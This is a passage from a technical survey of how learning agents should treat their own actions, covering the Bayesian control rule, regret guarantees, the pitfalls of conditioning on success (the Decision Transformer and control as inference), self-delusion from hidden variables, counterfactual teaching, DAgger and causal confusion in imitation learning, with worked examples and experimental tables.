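This does no harm if the experts for the tasks in the core all end up acting alike, which is the second condition, consistency. Consistency could fail in the example above if the policies for the first two hypotheses both stayed in region A but acted differently there. Ortega and Braun argue that a coherent designer would not have made the policies different, because both experts prefer A to B and the hypotheses agree about A, so what happens in B should be irrelevant. They compare this to Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a person who would make the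 same choice whether or not some event occurs should make that choice without knowing whether it occurs.

If the experts maximise the same utility, they can differ in such a case only when their policies are equally good. Switching between these policies can still be bad. For example, if one expert passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, an agent that alternates between them may hit it. If boundedness and consistency both hold, the agent's action probabilities almost surely converge to those of the correct expert, even though the agent may never find out which task it faces.

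### Two experiments

Ortega and Braun tested the rule on bandits with ten levers. They did 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each, drawing the payout probabilities at random for each run. They compared the rule with an ε-greedy agent, which usually pulls the lever with the best record and occasionally pulls one at random, and with Gittins indices, which give each lever a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Gittins indices solve the problem exactly when the prior is known and later rewards count for less.

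The ε-greedy agent improved quickly but then levelled off, pulling the best lever only about 60% of the time. The control rule eventually did as well as the Gittins indices, but it earned significantly less in the early rounds. The indices took several hours to compute beforehand, whereas the control rule needed no preparation.

The other experiment used a Markov decision process on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right, but 10% of the time it lands on a different neighbouring square from the one it intended. Reaching the goal earns 2.5 points and moves the agent to a random square. The grid also contains one-way barriers shaped like upside-down cups, which the agent can enter from any side but leave only at the bottom. Crossing a barrier earns 1 point, so an agent may keep circling through a cup instead of looking for the goal.

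Ortega and Braun compared the rule with R-learning, a method for maximising average reward, at three levels of exploration:

| Method | Average reward per step at the end of the run |
|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | 0.358 |
| R-learning, low exploration | 0.205 |
| R-learning, medium exploration | 0.306 |
| R-learning, high exploration | 0.231 |

These results are averages over ten runs. R-learning with low or medium exploration was ahead at first, and the control rule overtook it only after about 125,000 steps. The control rule finished 17% ahead of the best R-learning setting tested, but the comparison varied only the amount of exploration, so other settings might have narrowed the gap.

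Neither experiment tests the convergence theorem directly. The theorem covers a finite number of tasks, while payout probabilities and the values of squares on a grid can vary continuously. The grid experiment also relied on an approximate posterior.

### Sampling from beliefs is not planning

A Bayes-optimal planner considers every way the interaction could continue, including what it would learn, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. It gives up immediate utility for information exactly when it expects the information to gain it more utility later. An agent that draws a task and acts as that task's expert does not make this calculation, and Ortega and Braun acknowledge that the control rule is not Bayes-optimal.

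Suppose a player in the prize-or-frog game may open only one box, the prize is worth 10 points, and looking inside a box first deducts 1 point. A planner looks, then opens the right box, and earns 9 points. An expert who knows where the prize is never looks. If every expert is of this kind, the control rule gives looking a probability of zero, and the agent earns 5 points on average. If the prize moves to a random box before each new game, the agent continues to earn an average of 4 points less per game than the planner. The designer could avoid this by supplying an expert who does not know where the prize is and whose policy is to look first, but that means solving part of the planning problem in advance.

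Because past actions count as interventions in the derivation, Ortega and Braun's criterion takes them as given and can be minimised separately in each round. An action therefore gets no credit for making the right expert easier to identify in the next round.

Ortega and Braun give an example in which the rule is exponentially slower than a planner. In one environment, a reward comes only after k consecutive choices of action A, and any B sends the agent back to the start. In the other, A and B swap roles. A planner chooses A k times in a row. If the reward appears, the planner is in the first environment, and if not, it is in the second, so k rounds are always enough to identify the environment.

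An agent following the control rule starts with even odds, which don't change until it happens to choose the same action k times in a row. Until then it chooses A or B at random in every round, so getting k in a row takes 2^k − 1 rounds on average. For k = 10, that is 1,023 rounds, compared with the planner's ten.

One remedy is to follow each sampled expert for several rounds before drawing another. If the agent keeps the same expert for k rounds, it solves this problem as fast as the planner. Ortega and Braun point out that even this can fail if the required number of repetitions keeps growing. In their variant, which violates boundedness, the required number in round t is 10 × √t, so a planner needs 100 rounds, while the control rule usually never converges.

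Sampling can also explore too much. Leike and colleagues describe a set of n bandits in which one lever always gives a reward of 1 − ε, where ε is small. Of the n other levers, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing, and the agent does not know which one gives 1. The expert for each bandit pulls the lever that gives 1, so a sampling agent tries these levers one after another and wastes about n/2 rounds. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, it loses about 50 points in the first 100 rounds compared with an agent that knows the best lever. An agent that plans over 100 rounds pulls the lever that gives 0.99 every time and loses only 1 point.

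### Tractability and regret

The most practical reply to these examples is that a Bayes-optimal planner is usually impossible to build. Ortega and Braun note that the computation needed for an exact search grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With two actions and two observations, there are more than a trillion (4^20) possible histories after 20 rounds. Gittins indices avoid this search for bandits, but most problems have no such shortcut. Ortega and Braun add that a planner must do all this computation before it has any evidence that its prior is reasonable.

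This reply is strongest where the experts already exist. Otherwise, the designer must first compute a good policy for every task, which Ortega and Braun concede may also be intractable. The posterior can also be hard to calculate. Ortega and Braun leave open whether the control rule is a principled method with its own standard of optimality or an approximation to Bayes-optimal control.

Another reply is theoretical and uses regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the task from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round goes to zero. According to Leike and colleagues, earlier work showed that Thompson sampling achieves optimal regret in bandits and established regret bounds for it in Markov decision processes.

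Leike and colleagues extend the theory to any countable set of environments, including ones that depend on the whole history. Their agent follows each sampled policy for an effective horizon, a period long enough to contain nearly all the discounted future reward, before it samples again. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero, without assuming boundedness or consistency. If the environment also lets an agent recover from its mistakes, and the discounting meets mild conditions, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

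Bayes-optimal planners generally have no such guarantee, because they may stop exploring too soon. In the bandit above, a planner that discounts future rewards by 2% per round never looks for the lever with reward 1. It loses 0.01 points every round indefinitely, while the sampling agent stops losing once it has found that lever. After about 5,000 rounds, the sampling agent is ahead in total reward. The planner is still optimal under its own prior and discount rate, but the sampling agent does better when judged by long-run regret. Leike and Marcus Hutter had also shown that a sufficiently bad prior can keep a Bayes-optimal agent on an arbitrarily bad policy, as long as that policy yields some reward.

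The guarantees for sampling do not specify how quickly the agent improves, and they allow it to keep making mistakes as long as these become rarer. Leike and colleagues construct a case in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2 and a detour gives none, but the agent thinks the detour might start to give a reward at some later date. No finite record can rule out every such date, so the agent keeps trying the detour forever. Committing to a sampled policy for a whole horizon makes this worse, because the agent completes the detour even when turning back would be better. However, the agent needs this commitment in the environments that require k identical actions.

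Some mistakes are also irreversible. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent with this kind of long-run guarantee has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside. Once the agent is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so each is technically optimal and the guarantee still holds.

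## What goes wrong when an agent chooses actions by conditioning on success?

The Bayesian control rule needs an expert for every task. Often a designer has only a record of play, some of it good and some of it bad. One popular way to use such a record is to fix a desired outcome G, such as winning, and have the agent act as the recorded players did when they achieved it. The agent draws its action from

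P(a | G) = P(a) × P(G | a) / P(G)

where P(a) is how often the recorded players chose the action and P(G | a) is how often the outcome then followed. This is Bayes' rule, and it correctly describes what successful players did. As a policy, though, it can make an agent mistake luck for skill, adopt a false belief about a latent variable, or choose its first move as if somebody worse were going to play the rest.

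### Return-conditioned policies

In most versions the outcome is a return, the total reward over an episode. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), an early statement of the method, points out that even a mediocre episode is a good example of how to get a mediocre return. One can therefore train a network on every recorded episode, with the return as an extra input, and set that input to a high value when the network acts.

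The best-known network of this kind is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It predicts the next action from the recent states and actions and the return still to be collected. After each step, the operator subtracts the reward just received from this target return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the Decision Transformer scored an average of 74.7 on a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks, compared with 54.2 for Conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action, and 47.7 for plain imitation. According to *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), the Decision Transformer had more than 2,000 citations by June 2025.

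### Luck mistaken for skill

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, while another gives 10 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. An agent that conditions on a return of 10 always chooses the second action, because the first never gives 10. Its average return is 1, when the first action would have given it 5.

There is no confounder here, so P(G | a) equals P(G | do(a)), and a larger record would give the same result. The error arises because P(a | G) is calculated only from the episodes that paid 10, which leaves out the nine gambles in ten that lost. A decision-maker needs to know every possible outcome of each action.

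A better target helps in this case. If the recorded players chose both actions equally often, an agent that conditions on "at least 5" takes the safe action with probability 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%. But somebody has to know which target to set, and sometimes no target works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-armed bandit in which the recorded players rarely pull the good arm. Suppose the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and they pull it 10% of the time, while the bad arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and they pull it 90% of the time. Rewarded pulls of each arm then make up 9% of all pulls, so an agent that conditions on a reward of 1 pulls the two arms equally often. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the recorded players and 0.9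 for always pulling the good arm. The only other possible target is a reward of 0, which is worse.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Over H rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's average return falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest probability that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, and α is the probability that a recorded episode reaches the target. With unlimited data, an agent in a deterministic environment (ε = 0) reaches any return that occurs in the record. A little randomness soon makes the guarantee useless. If ε and α are both 1%, the permitted shortfall is larger than the highest possible return.

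Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, argue that the usual benchmarks hid this weakness, because most of them are deterministic or nearly so. They built three random tasks. In the simplest, a safe action always pays 1, and one of two gambles also pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the recorded players choose evenly among the three actions, an agent that conditions on a reward of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time. The other tasks were Connect Four against a random opponent and the puzzle game 2048. The table gives the best performance of each method, averaged over three training runs, where 1.0 is the maximum:

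| Task | Conditioning on the return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues' own method, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict how the environment responds. It then replaces each episode's return with the average return of its group. In the example with payoffs of 5 and 10, the natural groups are the two actions. Every gamble gets the label 1, including those that paid 10, so an agent conditioned on the highest label takes the safe action.

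The method follows from a theorem in the same paper. An agent trained this way can reliably achieve a goal if and only if the environment's responses, given the history, have the same probabilities in the episodes that reached the goal as in all episodes. A return of 10 fails this condition because the gamble always won in the episodes that reached it.

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) impose much the same condition on a learned summary of each episode's future. The summary may contain information about later actions but not about later chance events. They tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways, using 100 recorded episodes. It did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the recorded play was close to expert level, and outperformed it as the recorded play got worse.

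### Control as inference

An older line of work builds the conditioning into the theory of control. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to every round, which is "yes" with probability e^r for a reward of r. (This requires rewards of zero or less, but subtracting a constant from all of them changes nothing that matters.) Conditioning on "yes" in every round gives each path a probability proportional to

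P(path) × e^(total reward)

Conditioning on success is a reasonable way to plan in a deterministic environment, because the weight of each feasible path then depends only on its reward.

In a random environment, conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of the environment's responses. If the two actions are equally likely beforehand, the safe action in the example has weight e^5, or about 148. The gamble has weight 0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 × e^0, or about 2,204, nearly all of it from the winning case. The agent therefore gambles with probability 94%. In the conditioned model, a gamble wins with probability 99.96%, but the true probability is 10%. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can partly control the environment as well as its own actions, and warns that it leads to risk-seeking behaviour.

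His repair is to hold the environment's mechanisms fixed and let only the policy vary. The value of an action changes accordingly:

- Conditioning on success: Q(s, a) = r + log E[e^V(s')]
- Environment held fixed: Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s')]

Here s is the current state, s' is the next one, V is the value of a state and E is the average over the environment's possible responses. On the first line, a single excellent response can outweigh many bad ones, while the second weights the value of each response by its probability. Under the second line, the gamble is worth 1 and the safe action 5. The agent chooses with probabilities proportional to e^1 and e^5, so it takes the safe action 98% of the time. It still gambles 2% of the time because the repaired method maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Multiplying all rewards by a large constant makes the entropy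 negligible.

This repair is the policy intervention described earlier, but Levine justifies it in terms of inference, as a search through the distributions that some policy could produce for the one closest to the conditioned distribution.

Holding the mechanisms fixed assumes that the agent knows them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) stresses that reinforcement learning involves controlling an unknown system, so an agent has to infer the system's properties as well as plan. The paper recommends a modified method, K-learning, and relates it to Thompson sampling.

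### Success as evidence about the task

If a latent variable θ affects the outcome, an agent that conditions on achieving its goal changes its beliefs about θ. This update is unwarranted because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, choosing a goal is itself an action, so the choice provides no evidence about θ.

Suppose half of all mornings are icy and a driver wants to arrive on time. Driving fast always works on a dry road and never on ice. Driving slowly works 60% of the time on either. As in the earlier driving example, the recorded drivers knew the forecast. They drove fast on dry days and slowly on icy ones, so they were on time on 80% of days. Of their on-time days, 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% were dry.

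An automated car that has no forecast and conditions on arriving on time will therefore drive fast with probability 62.5%. It behaves as if its wish to be punctual had made the road more likely to be dry:

| How the car chooses its speed | Probability of driving fast | Probability of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on arriving on time | 62.5% | 53.75% |
| Copying the drivers' overall frequencies | 50% | 55% |
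| Always driving slowly | 0% | 60% |

Conditioning on success does worse here than copying the drivers without regard to success. The correct comparison uses the prior probability of ice and gives a probability of arriving on time of 0.5 for do(fast) and 0.6 for do(slow). If the car also treats its own speed as evidence about the ice, it makes a second error, self-delusion.

### Distrust of one's own later moves

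An agent can misjudge an action even if nothing about the environment is random or hidden. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2, whatever the later cards are. Any other sequence loses.

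Suppose that the record comes from players who choose every card at random. After a first diamond, such a player goes on to choose two more only one time in four. A first diamond therefore wins with probability 1/4 in the record and a first heart with probability 1/2. An agent that conditions on winning opens with a diamond with probability

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

If the agent does open with a diamond, it always chooses two more, because no other continuation wins. Its real chance of winning after a first diamond is therefore 1, but it chose its first card as if that chance were 1/4. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. They treat it as a form of confounding in which the latent variable is the player's identity. A first diamond is mostly evidence of a random player, who will probably fail to choose two more.

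A more ambitious target can make this worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example with a good and a bad opening, in which the recorded players seldom follow up the good one properly. Their probability of a total return of k is proportional to 0.1^k after the good opening and 0.25^k after the bad one. An agent that conditions on a return of 1 chooses the good opening 29% of the time, but only 1% of the time if it conditions on a return of 5. Only targets above half the number of rounds make the agent favour the good opening, and returns that high are very rare in the record. With 20 rounds, at most one episode in ten billion would reach such a target.

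For a related reason, return conditioning generally cannot join the good part of one episode to the good part of another, a process researchers call stitching. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) gives an example with recorded returns of 75, 80 and 81. A better combination of moves exists, but no target return takes the agent above 81. Planning methods that work backwards from the end avoid this problem because they evaluate each move assuming that good moves will follow.

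### Retraining on successful play

Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent play, collect its winning games, train it to imitate them, and repeat. In the card game, the first round of conditioning turns even odds into 1:2 against opening with a diamond. From then on the agent always completes the sequence, so a first diamond wins twice as often as a first heart, and each retraining doubles the odds:

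| Policy | Odds of diamond to heart | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 0.375 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1:2 | 0.667 |
| Retrained once | 1:1 | 0.750 |
| Retrained twice | 2:1 | 0.833 |
| Retrained three times | 4:1 | 0.900 |

They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the environment has finitely many states, actions and rounds, the only reward is a win or a loss at the end, and the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state. With one round, the policy after k repetitions is proportional to π0(a) × P(win | a)^k, where π0 is the starting policy, so the best action eventually dominates. For longer games, they argue backwards from the last round. Their proof describes the limit in terms of the best fixed sequences of actions, which is enough for the card game. If the environment responds at random, the best action depends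 on the state reached, so the argument must be applied to each state separately.

Retraining also removes the error about latent variables, because the success rates in a record of the agent's own play are interventional. In the driving example, slow driving would succeed 60% of the time on the car's own trips, and fast driving 50%. Each retraining then multiplies the odds of driving slowly by 1.2. After the third retraining, the car drives slowly a little more often than fast, and the odds reach ten to one after 16 retrainings in total.

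Retraining does not correct for luck, because it maximises the probability of whatever counts as success. If only a return of 10 counts, the agent will keep gambling however often it is retrained.

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a round of exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, provided that success is yes-or-no and the recorded players acted only on information the agent also has. The drivers with the forecast violate the second condition. If only the current action changes, the proportional gain in each state is (σ/μ)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of success rates across actions. For example, if two arms are chosen equally often and succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

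Russo also relates the procedure to REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy to increase its expected reward. If the agent collects fresh episodes after every small training step, imitating the successful ones moves the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE would. He cautions that repeated success conditioning doesn't force the agent to explore, so progress could stall.

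### Two experiments with transformers

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches, where the player may flip one switch per turn. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the last five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code. A small transformer trained on their games learned that the lock opens once the player has dealt with the last five switches, which is true of experts but not of a player who is guessing.

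They measured this delusion by the relative entropy between the network's predictions of the lock opening and the true probabilities. Retraining the network on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, reduced this from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks opened only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. A network trained only on random play opened 0.05%. One pass through the five unknown switches tries at most 6 of the 32 possible settings, enough to open 18.75% of locks. The retrained network apparently learned to predict that it might fail, but did not learn to keep trying.

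The other experiment used tic-tac-toe. They trained a network with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, in a format like the Decision Transformer's, and conditioned it on winning. It played against an opponent who moved at random, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. They then retrained it twice on 10,000 games that it had played as the first player. Averaged over four repetitions, its score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there.

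These gains agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence that the network had played worse because it predicted poor later moves. Its original training data contained every possible game once. Long games greatly outnumber short ones, so that data did not represent an opponent who moves at random, and retraining also gave the network its first accurate data on the opponent. The measured gap between the conditioned and unconditioned policies also did not shrink steadily, going from 4.48 to 4.05 and then to 4.63 for the first player. Douglas and colleagues say their theorem predicts a decline only in the limit.

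### Choosing what counts as success

Conditioning on success remains common despite these problems. Russo lists its uses in training language models, where developers sample many answers, keep the ones that score well and train the model to imitate them. Luck in his sense does not arise while a model writes a single answer, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text.

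Russo shows how to define success without favouring luck when rewards vary in size. The method scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return, so the chance of success equals the expected scaled return. In the example with payoffs of 5 and 10, the safe action is labelled a success half the time and the gamble one time in ten. An agent that starts with even odds between the two takes the safe action with probability 5/6 after conditioning on success, and retraining raises this further.

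*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) keeps the target return as an input but treats it as an index that selects one policy from a family. It proposes aligning these policies using Q-values, which estimate each action's expected return. This reintroduces the kind of calculation that return conditioning originally avoided.

Many practitioners count every episode whose reward exceeds some threshold as a success. Russo tests this on a simulated bandit with 100 arms. One arm reliably pays about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 and often pay close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds work much better than his own labelling rule, because the reliable arm's reward nearly always exceeds them and the other arms' rewards often fall short. At very high thresholds, the volatile arms exceed the threshold more often than the reliable one, and the agent does worse than it would by choosing arms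 at random.

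## Can correct treatment of one's own actions be learned from recorded behaviour?

The calculations so far assume that the developer has access to the mechanisms and can delete whichever factor an intervention requires. Developers usually have only a neural network trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Such a network can learn to treat its own actions correctly, but recordings of an expert are generally not enough to teach it.

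### A trained predictor answers one kind of question

Suppose a developer trains a network on records of the prize-or-frog game. Given "box 1 opened", the network predicts a prize with probability 0.9, which is right for the expert but not for a newcomer. The network has no input that means "box 1, opened by a newcomer". The developer can't calculate a newcomer's chance of a prize from the network's other outputs either, because records of the host's version of the game would have produced the same network.

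Ortega and colleagues trace the problem to the function's fixed signature (the inputs it accepts and the output it returns). A function for P(x_t+1 | past) cannot return P(x_t+1 | do(past)) unless it has separate inputs for intervened symbols and has learned from examples that contain them. If every symbol can be either "seen" or "done", there are 64 possible pasts of three binary symbols, and each may need a different prediction.

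An agent that always picks its own actions needs only a few of these cases. For the past a1, o1, a2, the agent does both actions and sees the observation, so a symbol's position shows whether it was done or seen, and only eight cases remain. A car whose human driver sometimes takes the wheel needs 32, because either the car or the driver may have produced each action.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

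Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a network on the cases an agent needs. It requires a collection of tasks, an expert who can be consulted during training, and a network with some form of memory. Each training episode runs as follows:

1. A program draws a task θ and reveals it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. The agent gives a probability for each possible action, then samples one and carries it out. This action enters the history.
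3. The expert, who knows θ and has seen the same history, names the action they would have taken instead. The agent's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The program then discards the expert's answer.
4. The agent forecasts the observation, and the environment responds to the action the agent really took. The loss is −log of the probability that the agent gave to this observation, which also enters the history.
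5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.

Training scores the agent's predicted observations against what happened, which is called factual teaching, and its actions against what the expert would have done, which is called counterfactual teaching. In the five-armed bandit, suppose that arm 1 is best and the agent, which has no preference yet, pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. The expert says "arm 1", so training raises the probability of choosing arm 1 at the start of an episode. But the history the agent takes into the next round is still "arm 3, no reward". If the history also contained the expert's answer, the agent would learn to rely on hints that it will not get after training.

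The training algorithm must also treat the sampled action as fixed. Otherwise, a loss in round 10 could change how the agent acts in round 1, for instance by favouring actions that make the expert easier to predict later.

### Why this converges to the interventional prediction

The proof considers one history at a time and asks which tasks lie behind it. During training, a task θ and a particular history occur together with probability

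P(θ) × ∏ π(a | past) × P(o | θ, past, a)

where π is the agent's current policy. The factor π does not depend on θ, so it cancels. Among all the training episodes that reach this history, the share with task θ is therefore the interventional posterior, P(θ | do(a_1:t), o_1:t). The expert's answers in those episodes have the frequencies

Σ_θ P(a_t+1 | θ, past) × P(θ | do(a_1:t), o_1:t)

Log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the answers, so the network does best by outputting this sum, which is the Bayesian control rule. The same argument applies to its forecasts of observations. As the policy changes during training, so does how often each history occurs, but the best output for a given history stays the same.

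Counting episodes in the bandit shows what the expert's comments add. The table follows 1,000 episodes that open with a pull of arm 3, first with the agent pulling at random and the expert commenting, then with the expert pulling:

| | Agent pulls, expert comments | Expert pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 200 | 600 |
| – of these, no reward | 50 | 150 |
| Another arm is best | 800 | 400 |
| – of these, no reward | 600 | 300 |
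| Share of unrewarded episodes in which arm 3 is best | 50/650 = 1/13 | 150/450 = 1/3 |
| Share of unrewarded episodes in which the expert next chooses arm 3 | 90/650 = 14% | 120/450 = 27% |

A network trained on the left-hand column learns the intervening agent's 14%, and one trained on the right-hand column learns the conditioning agent's 27%. This difference can arise even with the same network, loss and expert, because it depends on who took the actions before the expert's choice.

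Ortega and colleagues prove this for finite sets of symbols and a network flexible enough to represent the best solution. They do not report training a network this way. The loss gives no weight to histories the agent never produces, so the network's output for them could be anything.

### Why demonstrations alone do not suffice

Suppose only recordings of the expert are available. A developer could try to imitate the scheme by replaying a recorded episode. The agent outputs its probabilities for the first action, and the developer scores them against the expert's recorded action. The agent then samples its own action. If it picks arm 3 where the expert pulled arm 1, the developer can't continue the episode from the recording, because it shows neither the reward arm 3 would have given nor what the expert would have done next.

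Switching to another recording that begins with arm 3 does not solve the problem, because that recording may come from a different task. Arm 3 is best in 20% of all episodes but in 60% of those in which the expert opened with it. Switching therefore leads the agent to the same belief it would form by treating its own pull as evidence. Ortega and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the dataset contained every possible sequence, because θ influenced which sequences the expert produced.

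Sometimes no number of recordings can determine the right answer. Suppose an infallible expert always pulls the best arm, which pays out 75% of the time. The recordings look the same whether the other arms pay out 25% or 75% of the time. But if the agent pulls arm 3 once and gets no reward, the probability that the expert would choose arm 3 is 1/13 in the first case and 1/5 in the second.

The original expert, who pulls each inferior arm 10% of the time, produces more useful recordings. An episode of 1,000 rounds in which arm 1 is best contains about 100 pulls of arm 3, all made with the same θ, so one can estimate arm 3's expected reward from that episode alone. Vuorio and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. Their procedure estimates the environment's responses and the expert's policy separately for each recorded episode. It then averages the expert's policies, weighting each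 episode by how well its estimated environment fits what the agent has observed. In effect, each recorded episode serves as one of the tasks in the control rule.

They prove that this gives exactly the interventional policy if θ stays fixed within an episode, there are infinitely many infinitely long recordings, and every action keeps recurring in every state. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the recordings would have to show good drivers repeatedly making every possible mistake. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called this kind of offline learning an open problem and thought it would require assumptions about what the latent variable might be.

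### Asking the expert, or exploring without one

Asking an expert about situations that a learner got into is an older idea than the causal explanation. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the DAgger ("dataset aggregation") algorithm in 2010. The learner acts, the expert labels the states it reached with the right actions, and the learner trains on the growing collection. The aim was to prevent drift. A program trained to imitate recorded driving that strays a little from the centre of the lane is soon in a position that no good driver recorded, and may not have learned how to get back.

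Ortega and colleagues point out that drift becomes less of a problem as the learner predicts the expert better, whereas self-delusion remains however accurate the predictions are. Both problems have nearly the same remedy. According to Swamy and colleagues, counterfactual teaching is the same as FORWARD, an earlier interactive algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, when error is measured by log-loss. The training method therefore existed before 2021, but it became much clearer that year why hidden information makes it necessary.

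Swamy and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning on two simulated running robots. The expert knew the first robot's target speed, but the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow. The second robot was told its target speed only after 200 steps. Giving the cloned policies the last five steps of history made them perform worse on average. With DAgger, the history didn't worsen performance and eventually made the learner better at predicting the expert's actions. Each method had only four runs, but the pattern agrees with the bandit results.

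They also prove that early mistakes matter more for a clone than for an interactive learner. In the long run, an interactive learner's average shortfall depends on the errors it still makes late in an episode and on how hard a mistake is to recover from. The bound on a clone's shortfall depends on the sum of all its errors, including those from the first few rounds, when it could not yet have known the task. In some problems the clone's shortfall is that large.

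Experts are expensive, however, and it may be dangerous to put a human driver into the situations a half-trained car creates. Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's answers with exploration. Their agent first acts in the environment without knowing θ and trains a model to infer θ from how the environment responds. Since the exploring policy does not depend on θ, the model cannot learn to treat actions as evidence about θ. The model then estimates θ for each of the expert's recorded episodes, and the agent learns to copy the expert given that estimate.

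Vuorio and colleagues tested their method on a lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped and on two running robots with hidden targets. It clearly outperformed cloning on all three tasks. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, where an agent may set off in the wrong direction and DAgger has the advantage that the expert can show it how to recover. The environments were made noisy so that the expert's actions would be the easier clue to θ. The tests therefore show that the method can remove the delusion, but not how common the delusion is in practice.

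### Decision-pretrained transformers

A developer can also collect the expert's advice in advance. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a "decision-pretrained transformer". Each training example contains a set of interactions from a task, a state, and the best action for that state in that task. The network learns to predict the action from the interactions and the state. On a new task, its weights stay fixed and it adapts through the interactions in its input.

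In ordinary demonstrations, the same agent collects the interactions and supplies the actions to imitate. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) separates these roles, using a "context algorithm" to collect the interactions and an expert to supply the final action. The context algorithm doesn't know the task parameter θ, so its actions give no evidence about the task beyond what its observations already show. The expert knows θ but supplies only the final action, which serves as the training label. For these transformers, the ideal prediction doesn't depend on which context algorithm collected the data. If informed experts had supplied the context instead, the network would learn to treat its own past actions as evidence about the task.

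If a random player in the bandit pulls arm 3 once and gets no reward, the network should give arm 3 a probability of 1/13. Drawing actions from such probabilities amounts to Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues report that their network explored when it gathered its own data and was cautious when it relied on a fixed dataset, although they had not trained it to do either. They also prove that it can learn faster than the algorithms that collected its training data.

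Correct treatment of one's own actions can be learned from a fixed dataset, provided that uninformed players produced the histories and somebody who knew each task supplied the answers. These answers are easy to get in simulations, where the developer sets θ, but recordings of drivers or doctors seldom include them.

### Causal confusion

Imitators can also go wrong when they observe everything relevant. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the example of a car that learns to brake when its own brake light is on. An imitator may rely on anything that accompanies the expert's actions in the recordings, including effects of those actions such as the brake light, and these associations may no longer hold once the imitator is in control.

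"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compares clones, which are policies trained to copy an expert's recorded actions, with and without the expert's previous action in their input. The five simulated tasks included a hopping robot and the video game Pong. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as clones without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings more accurately than the other clones but scored lower when they played.

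de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained with a driving simulator based on a video game:

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model that made better predictions drove worse. However, the collision figures vary widely between runs, with a spread of 5.72 around 6.49. The comparison also can't be used to distinguish causal confusion from self-delusion, because a longer history can do harm in both cases.

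De Haan and colleagues propose solving this problem by finding out which inputs cause the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2^n possible sets of causes. They hide inputs at random during training so that a single network works with any of these sets, then try different sets in the environment and keep the one that earns the most reward. On the hopping robot and a simple car task, this method identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. Asking an expert to choose between the sets also worked on these two tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed on the video games.

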